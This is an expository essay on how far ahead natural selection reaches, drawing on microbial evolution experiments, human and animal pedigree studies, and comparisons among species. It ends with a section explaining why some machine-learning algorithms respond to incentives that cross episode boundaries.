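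This toggle could evolve without foresight, as the order of its mutations shows, even though a bacterium that has it seems prepared for a change that has not happened yet. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Adaptation with foresight* (2025) announced the result. Before the toggle spread, its gene and the DNA just in front of it had acquired 24 mutations, each of which produced the form that the bacteria needed at that moment. Some damaged the gene's protein, and others made up for the damage by causing the cell to read the gene more often, until it was reading it 30 times as much as the ancestor did. Frequent reading makes DNA more prone to slipping, so the gene became easier to mutate as a side effect of changes that were useful immediately.

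From then on, lineages differed in how reliably they could switch, and the reliable ones replaced those that failed. Because the same two conditions kept alternating, a lineage that had coped with past changes was equipped for the next one. The toggle would not have prepared the bacteria for a third condition that required an unrelated change.

A follow-up experiment separated early from late success most clearly. The team started 32 lineages from a bacterium with one extra copy of the sequence, made the populations 30 times smaller, and required a switch every 24 hours. Most lineages made the first switch by dropping the extra copy, while others made it by gaining copies. Both routes succeeded on the first day, but every lineage that had dropped the copy failed the next switch and went extinct. The lineages that lasted through all ten switches descended from those that had gained copies,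 and they ended with an average of eight extra copies.

*Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* presents the experiment as proof that evolvability can itself evolve. The experiment is strong evidence that this can happen under the right conditions, but Barnett and colleagues created those conditions. They set the deadlines, eliminated the lineages that missed them, and replaced the lost lineages. Without those replacements, all four groups would have died out early. They call their selection regime contrived and expect such strict conditions to be uncommon in nature. They think the closest natural parallel is in disease-causing bacteria, which must keep changing to survive the host's immune response and many of which carry similar mutable repeats.

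### Harm that appears in later generations

In other experiments, the late effect is damage to descendants. In survival of the flattest, for example, frequent mutation lets a slower type win because its mutants still function. Sanjuán, Cuevas and colleagues tested this in *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses* (2007), using two populations of vesicular stomatitis virus grown in hamster cells.

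The team let the two populations, which had different histories, adapt to the hamster cells for about 100 generations. The faster population contained the fittest individual viruses, but also many very unfit ones. Most viruses in the other population had middling fitness. To measure how much mutations hurt each type, the team bred 24 lines of each for about 25 generations. They started every round from a single randomly chosen plaque (a patch of dead cells where a virus has multiplied), which prevented selection from removing most harmful mutations. On average, a harmful mutation reduced fitness by an estimated 44 percent in the fast virus and 6 percent in the robust one.

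When the two types competed directly, the fast virus won. The team then repeated the competition with 5-fluorouracil, a drug that causes mutations. The robust virus did better as the dose rose, and it won above about 30 micrograms per milliliter. A second mutation-causing drug also helped the robust virus against the fast one. Simulations based only on the growth rates of individual viruses, measured without the drug, predicted that the fast virus would always win.

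The robust virus is unlikely to have won by being better at keeping the drug out of its genome, because it carried more mutations than its competitor after treatment. *On the possible role of robustness in the evolution of infectious diseases* describes a similar reversal in viroids, tiny RNA molecules that infect plants. The faster of two species won under normal conditions but lost to the more robust one when researchers exposed the plants to mutation-causing ultraviolet light.

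These tests show that a type can win because of the condition of its mutated descendants. However, the virus competitions lasted two days at most, so those descendants were only a few generations away. The researchers also compared two viruses that already differed at 53 places in their genomes, so they did not observe robustness evolving, and they did not know which differences made one virus robust.

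In the worm *C. elegans*, the delay is longer and the effect reverses between generations. Harris, Duxbury and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary trade-offs between intergenerational and transgenerational fitness effects*, starved newly hatched worms for seven days, which stops their development, and then fed them normally. They compared the descendants of these worms with those of worms that had started feeding after one day. Some descendants in each group also went through starvation themselves.

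Their main measure was rate-sensitive fitness, the growth rate implied by the number and timing of a worm's offspring. It gives more weight to offspring born early. The starved worms themselves scored 81 percent lower than worms from the comparison group. The effects on their descendants were as follows:

| Effect of an ancestor's starvation on rate-sensitive fitness | Descendants fed normally | Descendants starved themselves |
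|---|---|---|
| Offspring | +49% | +63% |
| Great-grand-offspring | −59% | −29% |

The offspring of starved worms had their young earlier, but did not have more in total. A researcher who stopped measuring after that generation would have concluded that a mother's starvation benefits her lineage.

This part of the study shows that one event can help one generation and harm another. It does not show selection acting on that difference, because all the worms belonged to one strain and no gene variants were competing. To study selection, Harris and colleagues simulated worms that multiplied until their food ran out, after which the larvae dispersed to a new food source. Half the competing worms had the pattern above, in which starvation helps offspring and harms great-grand-offspring, and the other half had descendants that were unaffected. After 1,000 simulated days, the worms with the trade-off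 had almost taken over.

That result depends on the boom-and-bust setting. If the effects on each generation simply multiply, the combined effect is a gain when the descendants are themselves starved (1.63 × 0.71 is about 1.16) and a loss when they are well fed (1.49 × 0.41 is about 0.61). This estimate is rough because it ignores the length of a generation and leaves out the grand-offspring, which the team did not measure (the simulation assumed that they fall in between). Harris and colleagues suggest that regular food shortages reduce the later harm, and that a stable environment might produce a different winner. The simulation counts the harm to great-grand-offspring in either case, so where the trade-off spreads, it does so because the earlier benefit is larger, not because the harm arrives too late to matter.

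### Greedy and restrained viruses

In the experiments so far, the late effects fell on an organism's own descendants. Phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, can also harm others that share their surroundings by using up the local supply of hosts. In Lehmann's model of resource use, restraint evolves more easily when descendants stay nearby and benefit from what their ancestors left.

Benjamin Kerr and colleagues (2006) tested a similar idea in *Nature* with the phage T4 and its host, *E. coli*. They spread both over a large network of small populations and varied only the pattern of migration. Greedy phages displaced restrained ones wherever the two shared hosts, but restrained phages produced more virus when they had a population to themselves. Restrained phages came to dominate when migration was restricted to short distances, while greedy phages evolved when migrants could go anywhere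 in the network.

*Unrestricted migration favours virulent pathogens in experimental metapopulations* (2010) later traced the greedy strategy to mutations at a single place in the phage's genome, *rI*. The greedy phages entered and left their hosts quickly, and killed the local bacteria so fast that they produced less virus overall. According to *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, a review, this matters more when movement is limited, because a greedy strain soon surrounds itself with hosts that are already infected and has nowhere to spread. A strain that can travel far reaches fresh hosts before the damage it causes limits its spread. *Social Bacteriophages* describes the same process as selection at two levels, since greedy phages grow faster within a local population but populations of restrained phages do better than populations of greedy ones.

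Restraint can also have a more immediate benefit. In *Fitness benefits of low infectivity in a spatially structured population of bacteriophages*, phages evolved on agar plates for 550 generations, and one mutation made them slower to attach to bacteria. A phage that attaches more slowly drifts farther before it infects a cell, and the mutants formed larger patches containing more virus. What looks like restraint may therefore spread a phage's own offspring over a wider area.

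Which variant of the phage lambda is ahead can depend on when researchers measure. In its latent form, lambda inserts its DNA into a bacterium's genome, and the bacterium copies it along with its own. A virulent mutant mostly kills its host and moves on to others. *Evolution of Virulence in Emerging Epidemics* reports that the mutant was far ahead early in an epidemic, when most bacteria were uninfected, but lost ground to the latent form as infection spread and new hosts became scarce. *Spatial Structure, Transmission Modes and the Evolution of Viral Exploitation Strategies* reports a later experiment in which the latent form won only when the epidemic spread locally, and long-range transmission cut the benefit of latency 500-fold.

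Local spread does not always favor restraint, however. Leggett, Wild and colleagues (2017), in *Fast-killing parasites can be favoured in spatially structured populations*, studied a phage whose fast-killing strains have an advantage when several viruses infect the same cell but are worse at reaching new hosts. Theory predicts that local spread favors parasites that transmit less, so in this phage it should favor fast killing. They tested this prediction in 24 networks of small populations over about 20 phage generations. Kerr's result therefore depends on the biology of the phage as well as on how far it travels.

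### When an early lead becomes permanent

In several of the virus experiments, researchers could reverse the result by changing one condition:

| Competitors | Early or fast type won | Late or slow type won |
|---|---|---|
| Fast and robust vesicular stomatitis virus | Normal mutation rate | High dose of a mutation-causing drug |
| Greedy and restrained T4 | Migration across the whole network | Migration over short distances |
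| Virulent and latent lambda, over time | Most bacteria uninfected | Most bacteria infected |

These reversals have different causes. The drug increased the damage that the fast virus passed on to its descendants. Short-distance migration made greedy phages and their descendants suffer more from the loss of the hosts they used up. With lambda, hosts ran short, so conditions changed during the competition. In these cases, the slow type never won merely because the experiment ran longer.

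The fate of the *E. coli* winners, by contrast, depended on whether they acquired better mutations within about 350 generations, before their deficit eliminated them. As with the dormant seeds, population size has only a modest effect on this time limit. In a population a tenth the size, the winners would have gone extinct about 50 generations sooner. But such a population also produces only a tenth as many new mutations per generation, so the winners would probably have taken much longer to acquire the ones they needed. In a small enough population, the losers would have taken over before a *spoT* mutation appeared in a winner.

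Woods and colleagues therefore expect similar cases only when a mutation's benefit depends strongly on the mutations already present, and only in large asexual populations, where competing lines accumulate several beneficial mutations before any one line can take over.

Barnett's bacteria had to change form by a deadline at every switch, and some of the mutations that met it were irreversible. Lineages kept going extinct after the toggle had evolved, and many of these extinctions involved bacteria that had stopped making cellulose by destroying the genes for it. These bacteria reached the required form as well as any other mutant but could not change back. Selection within the tube did not prevent this, because bacteria with a broken gene could grow as well that week as bacteria with a reversible mutation. The difference mattered only because other lineages were still alive and the researchers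 let them replace the extinct ones. In a single isolated tube, an irreversible mutation could have ended the whole population.

### From microbes to sexual animals

The bacteria and viruses in these experiments passed on their genomes more or less whole. Even *C. elegans*, the only animal used, consists mostly of hermaphrodites that fertilize themselves. In animals that mate with one another, recombination would change some of these results more than others.

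Sexual recombination might have removed the conflict in the *E. coli* experiment. When tested alone in the ancestral bacteria, the winners' version of *topA* was more beneficial than the losers' version. The losers were ahead because of the rest of their genomes, which asexual bacteria cannot exchange. In a sexual population, the better version of *topA* could have joined the losers' other good mutations within a few generations, and later combined with the *spoT* mutation, without one whole lineage having to outcompete the other.

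Mutators depend even more on asexual inheritance, because recombination soon separates them from the mutations they cause. According to *Changes in Intrinsic Antibiotic Susceptibility during a Long-Term Evolution Experiment*, six of the twelve *E. coli* populations evolved mutation rates about 100 times as high as the ancestor's, although most of these lines later evolved lower rates. *Shaping microbiology for 75 years* describes how mutators in bacteria that infect people spread along with mutations for drug resistance, and how their lines later accumulate damage.

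The toggle in *Pseudomonas* is less vulnerable to recombination because the repeated sequence and the mutations it causes are at the same place in the gene. The mutations that made the gene easier to mutate are also within it or right beside it. The selection among lineages would be harder to replicate in sexual animals. Each tube started from a single colony, so the fate of a whole genome depended on whether one lineage could switch. Animal populations seldom pass through a single individual every few days, and migrants that breed with residents reduce the differences between populations.

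The phage results on restraint depend least on asexual reproduction. They depend on whether descendants stay close to the effects of their ancestors' behavior, and Lehmann's model gives the same decline in relatedness over time when every individual has two parents. But a local population founded by one phage contains only its copies, apart from new mutations, while a group of animals is usually a mixture of families. Restraint in animals would therefore tend to benefit more competitors.

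The bacteria also differ from humans in population size and generation time. The *E. coli* populations restart each day from about five million cells, while the ancestral human population had an effective size of about 20,000, so a human variant with a comparable deficit would have had less time to recover and far fewer new mutations to help it. The 883 generations of the replays took about four months, all in the same medium at the same temperature, but at 25 years per generation, 883 human generations would take about 22,000 years, reaching back to the last ice age.

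## Evidence from family trees and from the comparison of species

Researchers can follow families through church registers or decades of fieldwork and see who still has descendants many generations later. For longer periods, they can compare related species and see which traits are associated with survival. Neither method gives the control of experiments with bacteria, where researchers can freeze a population and replay its history, so it is harder to tell the effects of a trait from luck.

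### Ten generations in two Swiss parishes

*The long-lasting legacy of reproduction* (Young, Chesterton and colleagues, 2023) estimated people's genetic contributions using a genealogical archive from Linthal and Elm, two parishes in the Swiss canton of Glarus. The archive covers people born between 1562 and 1996. A person's genetic contribution is the expected share of a later generation's genes that descends from that person. The team assumed that every parent passes on half of their genes, and traced all lines of descent to the people living in each parish in 1990. They included only people whose contributions had stopped changing much relative to one another, which took about eight generations. These people were born, on average, about ten generations, or 320 years, before 1990.

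Of 3,475 people, 73 percent contributed nothing to the 1990 population. About 53 percent had no grandchildren, mostly because they died young or never had children. Another 20 percent had at least one grandchild, but their line later disappeared from the parish. Some of these lines may continue elsewhere, since typically about 40 percent of the descendants who did not continue a line locally had moved away.

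For the 2,230 people with sufficiently complete records, the team compared four ways of predicting the long-run contribution:

| Measure | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Lifespan | 13% |
| Number of children | 28% |
| Number of children who reached adulthood | 32% |
| Number of grandchildren | 57% |

It might seem that grandchildren predict better because selection acts over two generations, but chance alone would produce the same pattern. Suppose that everyone in a large, stable population has two children on average, and only luck determines who has more. A person's own luck adds some variation to their long-run contribution. Their children's luck adds half as much, because there are two children on average and each carries half of the parent's genes (2 × (½)² = ½). Their grandchildren's luck adds a quarter as much, and so on:

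total variation = 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2

The number of children reflects only the first term, so it explains 50 percent of the variation. The number of grandchildren reflects the first two terms and explains 1.5/2, or 75 percent. The Swiss percentages are lower, as expected in small parishes with a lot of migration, and they come from a different statistical model. But delayed effects aren't needed to explain why the number of grandchildren accounts for more of the variation than the number of children.

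Young and colleagues also tested whether counting children overstates the long-run contributions of large families, whose children might do worse because they compete for food or land. They found instead that people with more children had children who each contributed slightly more. So in these parishes, the number of children was a roughly unbiased guide to long-run contributions.

Even a much higher correlation would not mean that selection responds only to the number of children. Suppose one Swiss villager in a thousand had carried a gene variant that produced larger families but made all great-grandchildren who inherited it sterile. Because so few people carried the variant, the number of children would have predicted long-run contributions across the whole population almost as well as before, yet the variant would have disappeared.

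A correlation between generations may reveal little about genes, as Icelandic records show. *The impact of parental investment on lifetime reproductive success in Iceland* (Lynch and Lynch, 2017) found a correlation of 0.63 between people's numbers of children and grandchildren, but no overall correlation between the family sizes of parents and their children. Genetic data from modern Icelandic siblings gave a heritability of zero for number of children. People with more children had more grandchildren simply because there were more children to have them, and the chance model above gives a correlation of 0.82. The heritability estimate suggests that most of the differences between these families were not genetic, though it does not prove that no gene affects family size.

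### Sparrows, sheep and the role of luck

Results are similar for song sparrows on Mandarte Island in Canada, which live much shorter lives than Swiss villagers. *Individuals’ expected genetic contributions to future generations, reproductive value, and short‐term metrics* (Reid, Nietlisbach and colleagues, 2019) used a complete family tree for a population that averaged 73 adults. The researchers assigned each of 139 adult birds a unique imaginary gene copy and simulated its inheritance down the tree 8,000 times. After 20 years, or about eight generations, 67 percent of the females and 71 percent of the males had left no copies.

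The number of nestlings a bird produced correlated with its long-run contribution at about 0.4 to 0.5, and the number of offspring that survived to age one correlated at about 0.6 to 0.7. Most lifetime measures explained less than half of the variation in long-run contributions. On average, though, they were close to unbiased, so a bird with twice the usual number of offspring could be expected to make roughly twice the usual contribution.

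The choice of measure can still change which traits appear to be under selection. Van de Walle, Larue and colleagues (2022), in *Different proxies, different stories*, compared seven measures of fitness in female bighorn sheep in Alberta. Four covered a single lifetime and three extended to about two generations. Correlations between the measures ranged from 0.30 to 0.91 and averaged 0.60. Counts of a ewe's lambs suggested stronger selection on her age at first birth, while her genetic contribution two generations later suggested stronger selection on her weight at weaning.

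Counting descendants over more generations isn't automatically better. Van de Walle and colleagues warn that it mixes selection on the mother with the response to that selection in her descendants. If a heavy ewe has heavy daughters who breed well, counting her granddaughters credits her with the effects of her daughters' weight as well as her own. The same problem arises with the salmon's eggs. The sheep study also followed only two generations, mostly through females, so it can't show which measure best predicts contributions after ten generations.

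Readers can easily mistake the unexplained variation in these studies for selection on delayed effects. To test how much of it chance can produce, Borger, Komdeur and colleagues (2023), in *The estimation of reproductive values from pedigrees*, simulated populations in which all organisms of the same age had the same probabilities of surviving and reproducing. After ten time steps, chance alone had left most organisms with no descendants and a few with many.

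The team then let a trait evolve that increased reproduction in the first year of life but reduced survival to the second. Theory predicted that the trait would settle at 0.5, and it came close in every simulation, even though estimates of second-year organisms' value, based on counting their descendants, differed by orders of magnitude between simulations. Selection was therefore consistent despite the variation in family histories, because its direction depended on averages over many carriers of each variant.

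Borger and colleagues conclude that we can learn little about evolution from a single individual's number of descendants. They mainly criticize the use of family trees to compare classes of individuals, such as young and old. Their criticism does not undermine the finding that the number of children partly predicts long-run contributions in Glarus, but it does mean that we cannot infer how far ahead selection reaches from either the 28 percent explained or the 72 percent unexplained. A direct test would have to compare many carriers of a gene variant with many non-carriers over the same generations.

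### Hyenas that inherit their mother's rank

Some of the differences between spotted hyena families clearly come from inherited social rank rather than luck. A young hyena inherits its mother's rank, and high-ranking animals get the best food and dens. Daughters usually stay in the clan and keep this advantage, while sons usually leave and lose it. In *The legacy of privilege*, Mosna, Courtiol and colleagues (2026) followed the hyenas of the Ngorongoro Crater in Tanzania for 29 years and measured how unequally they reproduced.

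| Smallest share of animals that produced half of all… | Females | Males |
|---|---|---|
| Offspring | 19.5% | 19.8% |
| Grandoffspring | 8.2% | 12.4% |
| Great-grandoffspring | 6.0% | 9.4% |

The number of offspring varied as much among females as among males. Two generations later, inequality was clearly greater among females, because successful mothers had daughters who were also successful. In each of the eight clans, the female with the most living descendants had held the top rank at some point, and most of these females had been dead for over a decade when the researchers counted their descendants.

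The researchers checked whether family size alone could explain why top-ranking females, who had larger families, were increasingly common among the ancestors of later animals. They reassigned mothers at random within each clan, which preserved differences in family size but broke the inheritance of rank. In the randomized data, the share of ancestors born to top-ranking mothers rose by a factor of 1.15 with each generation traced back, compared with 1.32 in the real data. None of the 1,000 randomized datasets reached 1.32.

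Rank passes from mother to daughter socially, not through genes, so these results do not show that any gene spread. But if a gene helped a female reach the top rank, a count of her own offspring would miss the part of its benefit that came through daughters and granddaughters who inherited her rank, including after her death.

### Grandmothers

Women commonly live for decades after their last child is born. If fitness were just the number of offspring, nothing a woman did in those decades could affect it. Lahdenpera, Lummaa and Helle (2004), in *Fitness benefits of prolonged post-reproductive lifespan in women*, examined records of about 500 Finnish and 2,300 Canadian women from farming communities of the 18th and 19th centuries. In both countries, women had about two more grandchildren for every ten years they lived past 50. Long-lived women had not had more children, and the relationship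 remained when the team controlled for number of children.

In Finland, people whose mothers were still alive began having children 2.4 years earlier than those whose mothers had died, had their first few children closer together, and raised more children to adulthood. The grandmother's presence made no difference to the survival of children under two, who were still breastfeeding, but it made older children more likely to survive. Healthy or wealthy families might have had both long-lived grandmothers and more surviving children, so the researchers controlled for social class and compared siblings who started families while their mother was alive with those who started after she died. People who lived in the same village as their mother also had more children than those who lived more than 20 kilometers away. These checks make a causal effect more likely, but cannot establish it as firmly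 as an experiment would.

Later work found limits to the benefit. Chapman, Pettay and colleagues (2019), in *Limits to Fitness Benefits of Prolonged Post-reproductive Lifespan in Women*, studied 5,815 Finnish children. Those aged two to five had about 30 percent higher odds of survival if they had a living maternal grandmother between 50 and 75 than if she had died. Infants had about 37 percent lower odds of survival if their paternal grandmother was alive and over 75 than if she had died. Paternal grandmothers often lived in the same household, so a frail one may have competed with the infant for food and care. The 2004 study found that sons and daughters benefited about equally from a living mother, but Chapman, Lahdenperä and colleagues (2021), in *Offspring fertility and grandchild survival enhanced by maternal grandmothers*, attribute the benefits to grandmothers on the mother's side.

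The effect also depends on living conditions. In *Grandmother effects over the Finnish demographic transition*, Chapman and Lummaa (2024) found that the link between grandmothers and child survival weakened as Finland industrialized and fewer children died. Women with living mothers or mothers-in-law still tended to have shorter gaps between births. In *Demography of grandmothering*, Page, Dyble and colleagues (2025) found that among the Agta, who hunt and gather in the Philippines, maternal grandmothers provided only 3 percent of the care infants received. Many grandmothers had died or lived in another camp. On average, women's health declined only about seven years after their own children became independent. The study covered just 78 children and 29 grandmothers, but it suggests that the Finnish results may not apply to all human societies, past or present.

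There is a separate dispute over whether grandmothers' help explains menopause. Elephants have no menopause, yet *Nearby grandmother enhances calf survival and reproduction in Asian elephants* (Lahdenperä, Mar and Lummaa, 2016) reports that calves of young mothers had an eightfold lower risk of death when their grandmother lived with them. *Menopause Averted a Midlife Energetic Crisis With Help From Older Dependent Children* (Hagen, 2026) describes rival accounts, including one in which women stopped reproducing early because they were likely to outlive their husbands and lack the resources to raise young children alone. *Avoidance of reproductive conflict and the evolution of menopause in chimpanzees* also lists explanations in which menopause is a by-product, for example of longer lifespans.

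The outcome of that dispute does not affect the selection horizon. Grandmothers' help is a good counterexample to the claim that only offspring count, but a weaker one to a limit of one lifetime, because a grandmother can help only while she is alive.

### Self-fertilizing plants that leave fewer species

Family trees rarely cover more than a few centuries, so biologists compare species to study longer periods. One of the best-known results comes from the nightshade family, which includes tomatoes, potatoes and tobacco.

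Many nightshades are self-incompatible, meaning they reject their own pollen. Mutations often disable this system, letting the plant fertilize itself. Within a population, such a mutation can have a large advantage. In a stable population, an ordinary plant is on average the mother of one successful seed and the father of another, and passes half of its genes to each, for a total of one full set. A plant that fertilizes its own seed passes on a full set through that seed alone. If it also fathers a seed on a neighbor, its total is 1.5. Inbreeding cancels this advantage only if it makes self-fertilized seeds less than half as successful as others. Self-fertilization also allows a plant to reproduce without mates or pollinators nearby.

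In *Species Selection Maintains Self-Incompatibility* (2010), Emma Goldberg and colleagues asked why self-incompatible nightshades still exist. They fitted a statistical model to an evolutionary tree of several hundred species and estimated how often each kind of species split in two or went extinct. Self-compatible species split at a higher rate but went extinct at a much higher rate still, so self-incompatible species diversified faster overall.

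A hypothetical family of plants shows how differences in how fast species multiply can preserve a trait that individual species keep losing. Suppose self-incompatible species become self-compatible at a rate of 10 percent per million years and never change back. If both kinds of species multiply equally fast, the self-incompatible share falls below 1 percent in 50 million years. But if self-incompatible species multiply at a net rate of 30 percent per million years, before counting these losses, and self-compatible ones at 5 percent, the self-incompatible share settles at 60 percent.

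This gets around the limit that arises when a harmful variant replaces its competitors before the harm appears. Even if self-compatible plants replace all others within one nightshade species, related species still have the older version of the gene, and those species can keep multiplying after the self-compatible one dies out. A gene's effect on extinction can therefore influence how common the gene is across the family millions of years after it arose.

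In 2015, Daniel Rabosky and Goldberg herself showed that this method often links a trait to diversification when there is no real connection, because some other feature made one branch of the tree grow faster. Its estimates of extinction rates are especially uncertain when the data include only living species. Rosana Zenil-Ferguson and colleagues, including Goldberg, reanalysed the nightshades in 2019 using 29 models, some of which allowed for an unknown additional cause. Breeding system still helped to explain diversification, but so did the unknown factor, so self-incompatibility is probably not the whole explanation. Many self-compatible species also continue to cross with other plants, so the comparison is not simply between inbreeding and outbreeding.

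### Why most asexual animals seem to be recent

Asexual reproduction can have an even larger short-term advantage. If males contribute only sperm and every female has two offspring, a sexual female has one daughter on average, while an asexual female has two. All else being equal, the ratio of asexual to sexual females doubles every generation. An asexual lineage that began as one female in a million would make up half of all females after about 20 generations.

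Only about one animal species in a thousand is entirely asexual. These species are mostly at the tips of the evolutionary tree, scattered among sexual relatives, and few large, old groups lack sex altogether. The traditional explanation is that an asexual lineage (all the descendants of one asexual founder) does well at first and then dies out because, without recombination, it cannot easily remove harmful mutations or combine useful ones.

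Their apparent youth could also be due to chance. In 2008, Karel Janko and colleagues pointed out that if sexual species keep producing new clones, and only a limited number can coexist, new clones will continually replace old ones by chance. Most clones alive at any time will then be young, even if age does them no harm. As with the simulated family trees, a high extinction rate is not in itself evidence of selection.

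The evidence from individual cases is mixed. The Amazon molly, an all-female fish, has existed for roughly 100,000 years, and a 2018 genome study found little sign of genetic decay. Bdelloid rotifers, microscopic freshwater animals, were long the standard example of a group that had gone without sex for tens of millions of years. More recent genetic studies suggest that at least some of them exchange genes, which weakens them as a counterexample. Genetic evidence published in 2021 does support a long history without sex in a species of soil mite.

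Age estimates for asexual lineages are also unreliable. Biologists often base them on the genetic distance between a lineage and its closest known sexual relative, so the estimate will be too high if a closer relative has died out or nobody has sampled it. Biologists have established that old asexual groups are rare, but they are much less certain how much of that rarity comes from the long-term disadvantages of giving up sex.

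### When selection favors a dead end

Some traits spread even though the organisms that carry them have no long-term future. In a 1994 paper on the virulence of microbes, Bruce Levin and James Bull called one version of this "short-sighted evolution". Bacteria that cause meningitis normally live harmlessly in the nose and throat, from which they spread to other people. A mutant that can invade the blood and the fluid around the brain finds nutrients and few competitors there, so it multiplies quickly. But bacteria in that fluid seldom reach another person, and the mutant's descendants die when the patient dies or treatment succeeds.

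This is not evidence that selection can respond only to short-term effects. If the harmful mutants arise anew in each patient and never spread to anyone else, the bacteria that pass from throat to throat do not carry those mutations. Selection over many infections would then have no inherited difference to act on, unless some strains are more prone than others to produce such mutants. Those strains would do worse over time only if producing the mutants made them less likely to spread.

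Later genetic evidence supports the idea for some infections more than for others. In 2017, Bernadette Young and colleagues compared *Staphylococcus aureus* from patients' noses with bacteria from the same patients' infections. The infecting bacteria had extra mutations in genes that affect how they interact with the body, which suggests adaptation inside the patient. Another study that year compared bacteria from the blood and brain fluid of people with meningitis and found almost no evidence of adaptation to the brain fluid. Spread from the blood to the brain fluid may have depended more on luck or a vulnerable patient than on new mutations.

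HIV evolves faster within patients than it does across the epidemic. One explanation is that copies of the virus lie dormant in long-lived cells and later start new infections, having missed years of adaptation to one patient's immune system. If so, much of the short-sighted evolution within a patient never reaches the next patient.

Selection can even drive a whole population extinct, which is called evolutionary suicide. Suppose a lake supports 2,000 fish, which can't find enough mates if their number falls below 1,000. A greedier variant takes food from its neighbors and leaves more young, but once every fish is greedy, the lake supports 20 percent fewer, or 1,600. Further variants of the same kind reduce the population to 1,280, then 1,024, then 819, which is below the threshold, and the fish die out.

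The minimum number of fish matters because evolutionary suicide requires a sudden collapse of this kind, as Mats Gyllenberg and Kalle Parvinen showed in 2001 for a broad class of models. If a population shrank gradually toward zero, the few remaining individuals would hardly compete. Selection would then favor whatever grew best in an almost empty environment, and the population would recover.

Experiments have come close to the full process. In 2003, Francesca Fiegna and Gregory Velicer mixed normal *Myxococcus xanthus*, a bacterium that cooperates to form spores when it starves, with cheaters that exploit this cooperation. They put the mixtures through repeated cycles of starvation and growth. Some cheaters persisted without much effect on the total population and some died out, but others drove the population extinct. The researchers chose the cheaters beforehand, so the experiment tested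 whether cheaters can cause a collapse, not how cheating originates. Clear cases in nature are scarce, partly because an extinct population leaves little evidence of what destroyed it.

### How much selection among species can do

If many populations exist and only some evolve in self-destructive ways, the others can take over the habitat those populations leave empty. The same process can operate among species. Most biologists accept that species with certain traits multiply faster than species without them, but they disagree about whether to call this selection among species in its own right. Self-incompatible plants may avoid extinction simply because their offspring are more varied, in which case the species-level pattern results from a property of individual plants. This disagreement makes little difference to the selection horizon, since the genes for self-incompatibility become more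 common across the family either way.

The population geneticist R. A. Fisher argued in 1930 that competition among species could explain very little, because there are so few species and they last so long. The nightshade family has about 2,700 species. If each lasts two million years on average, about 1,350 go extinct every million years. A single annual species with a million plants has a trillion deaths over the same period, several hundred million times as many. Selection within that species can therefore act on tiny differences in leaf shape or flowering time, while selection among species has too few trials to do so. Related species also differ in so many ways that a useful trait often goes extinct along with a harmful one.

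Fisher allowed a possible exception for sex, which affects the prospects of a whole species. Leonard Nunney developed this idea in 1989, arguing that selection among lineages favors those in which asexual mutants seldom arise. Mammals may be an example. Some of their genes work only when inherited from the father and others only when inherited from the mother, so an embryo without a father normally can't develop. To fit Nunney's argument, species that already had this arrangement need only have lasted longer than those without it, even if selection among species didn't produce it.

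Selection among species can extend the selection horizon to millions of years, but only for traits that strongly affect extinction or the formation of new species. Even then, it acts on traits that arose for other reasons. It would poorly explain the details of human motivation, because paleontologists recognize only about 20 species on the human branch since it split from the chimpanzee branch.

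## Machine-learning experiments on incentives that cross episodes

Selection among species can preserve a trait that selection within each species tends to remove. Machine learning can also select at two levels. One algorithm adjusts a model after every episode, while a second algorithm, or a team of developers, compares whole models and keeps the best. The whole process may then respond to consequences that the first algorithm ignores, even if the designers meant each episode to be separate.

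Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with agents simple enough for the researchers to trace the cause of their behavior. They call an incentive present if some behavior would earn more reward, and hidden from a learner if training does not make that behavior more common than it would be by chance. They wanted to know whether changing the training algorithm, but not the rewards, could make agents respond to a hidden incentive.

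### A reward left for the next day

Carlsmith illustrates the problem with an agent that each day can either take a reward of 1 for itself or leave a reward of 10 for the next day's agent. If every agent leaves the 10, each one after the first receives 10, compared with 1 if every agent takes the 1. But if a day counts as an episode, leaving the 10 always lowers that episode's total by 1.

The 2020 experiment has the same structure with different payoffs. An agent repeatedly plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action:

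| Agent's previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting adds 0.5 to the current step's reward and subtracts 1 from the next step's, so an agent that always cooperates gets 0 per step and one that always defects gets −0.5. The researchers set the learning algorithms to count only the reward from the current step, which should have made the agents defect. They treated cooperation as a failure because it meant a supposedly short-sighted learner had responded to a longer-term incentive.

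### Why policy gradients led to defection

A policy-gradient algorithm directly adjusts the probability of each action according to the reward that follows. In this experiment the agent could not observe its previous action, so it had a single probability of cooperating, p. On average, the algorithm changes that probability as follows:

push toward defecting ∝ p × (1 − p) × (R_D − R_C)

R_D and R_C are the rewards for defecting and cooperating from the same starting point. If the agent has just defected, R_D is −0.5 and R_C is −1; if it has just cooperated, R_D is 0.5 and R_C is 0. Defecting earns 0.5 more in both cases, so the agent is always pushed toward it. Earlier cooperation raises both rewards by 1, which leaves the difference unchanged. As this predicts, Krueger and colleagues found that plain policy-gradient agents almost never learned to cooperate.

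The result depends on counting only the current step's reward. If the algorithm also counted the next step's reward, multiplied by a discount factor γ, the difference would become 0.5 − γ, and training would favor cooperation if γ exceeded 0.5.

Carlsmith was unsure whether this kind of algorithm would always lead to defection. Suppose that half of all days begin with the 10 already waiting, and that training reinforces an action according to how far its reward exceeds the expected reward. An agent that cooperates on a good day gets 10 when it expected about 5.5, so training reinforces cooperation. But defecting on the same day would have earned 11, and on a bad day it earns 1 instead of 0. A lucky run of good days could reinforce cooperation for a while, but defecting still earns 1 more on average, provided that the agent's choice each day is independent of how that day began.

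### How Q-learning sometimes led to cooperation

Q-learning can break that condition. It estimates a value for each action and usually chooses the action with the higher value. In this experiment, the estimate was the average of all rewards that had followed the action so far. To keep exploring, the agent chose an action at random one time in ten.

If cooperation and defection had been equally common on the previous step, the averages would be 0 for defecting and −0.5 for cooperating, and the agent would defect. But an agent that cooperates now has usually been cooperating for some time, so most of the rewards in its average for cooperating come from steps that followed cooperation, while many in its average for defecting come from steps that followed defection. Each average therefore reflects both the effect of the action and the circumstances in which the agent tends to take it.

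This can keep an agent cooperating for a long time. When it defects at random, it earns 0.5, which raises the average reward for defecting. Once that average exceeds the one for cooperating, the agent starts to defect regularly. But only the first defection in a run earns 0.5, and each later one earns −0.5, so the average soon drops again and the agent goes back to cooperating.

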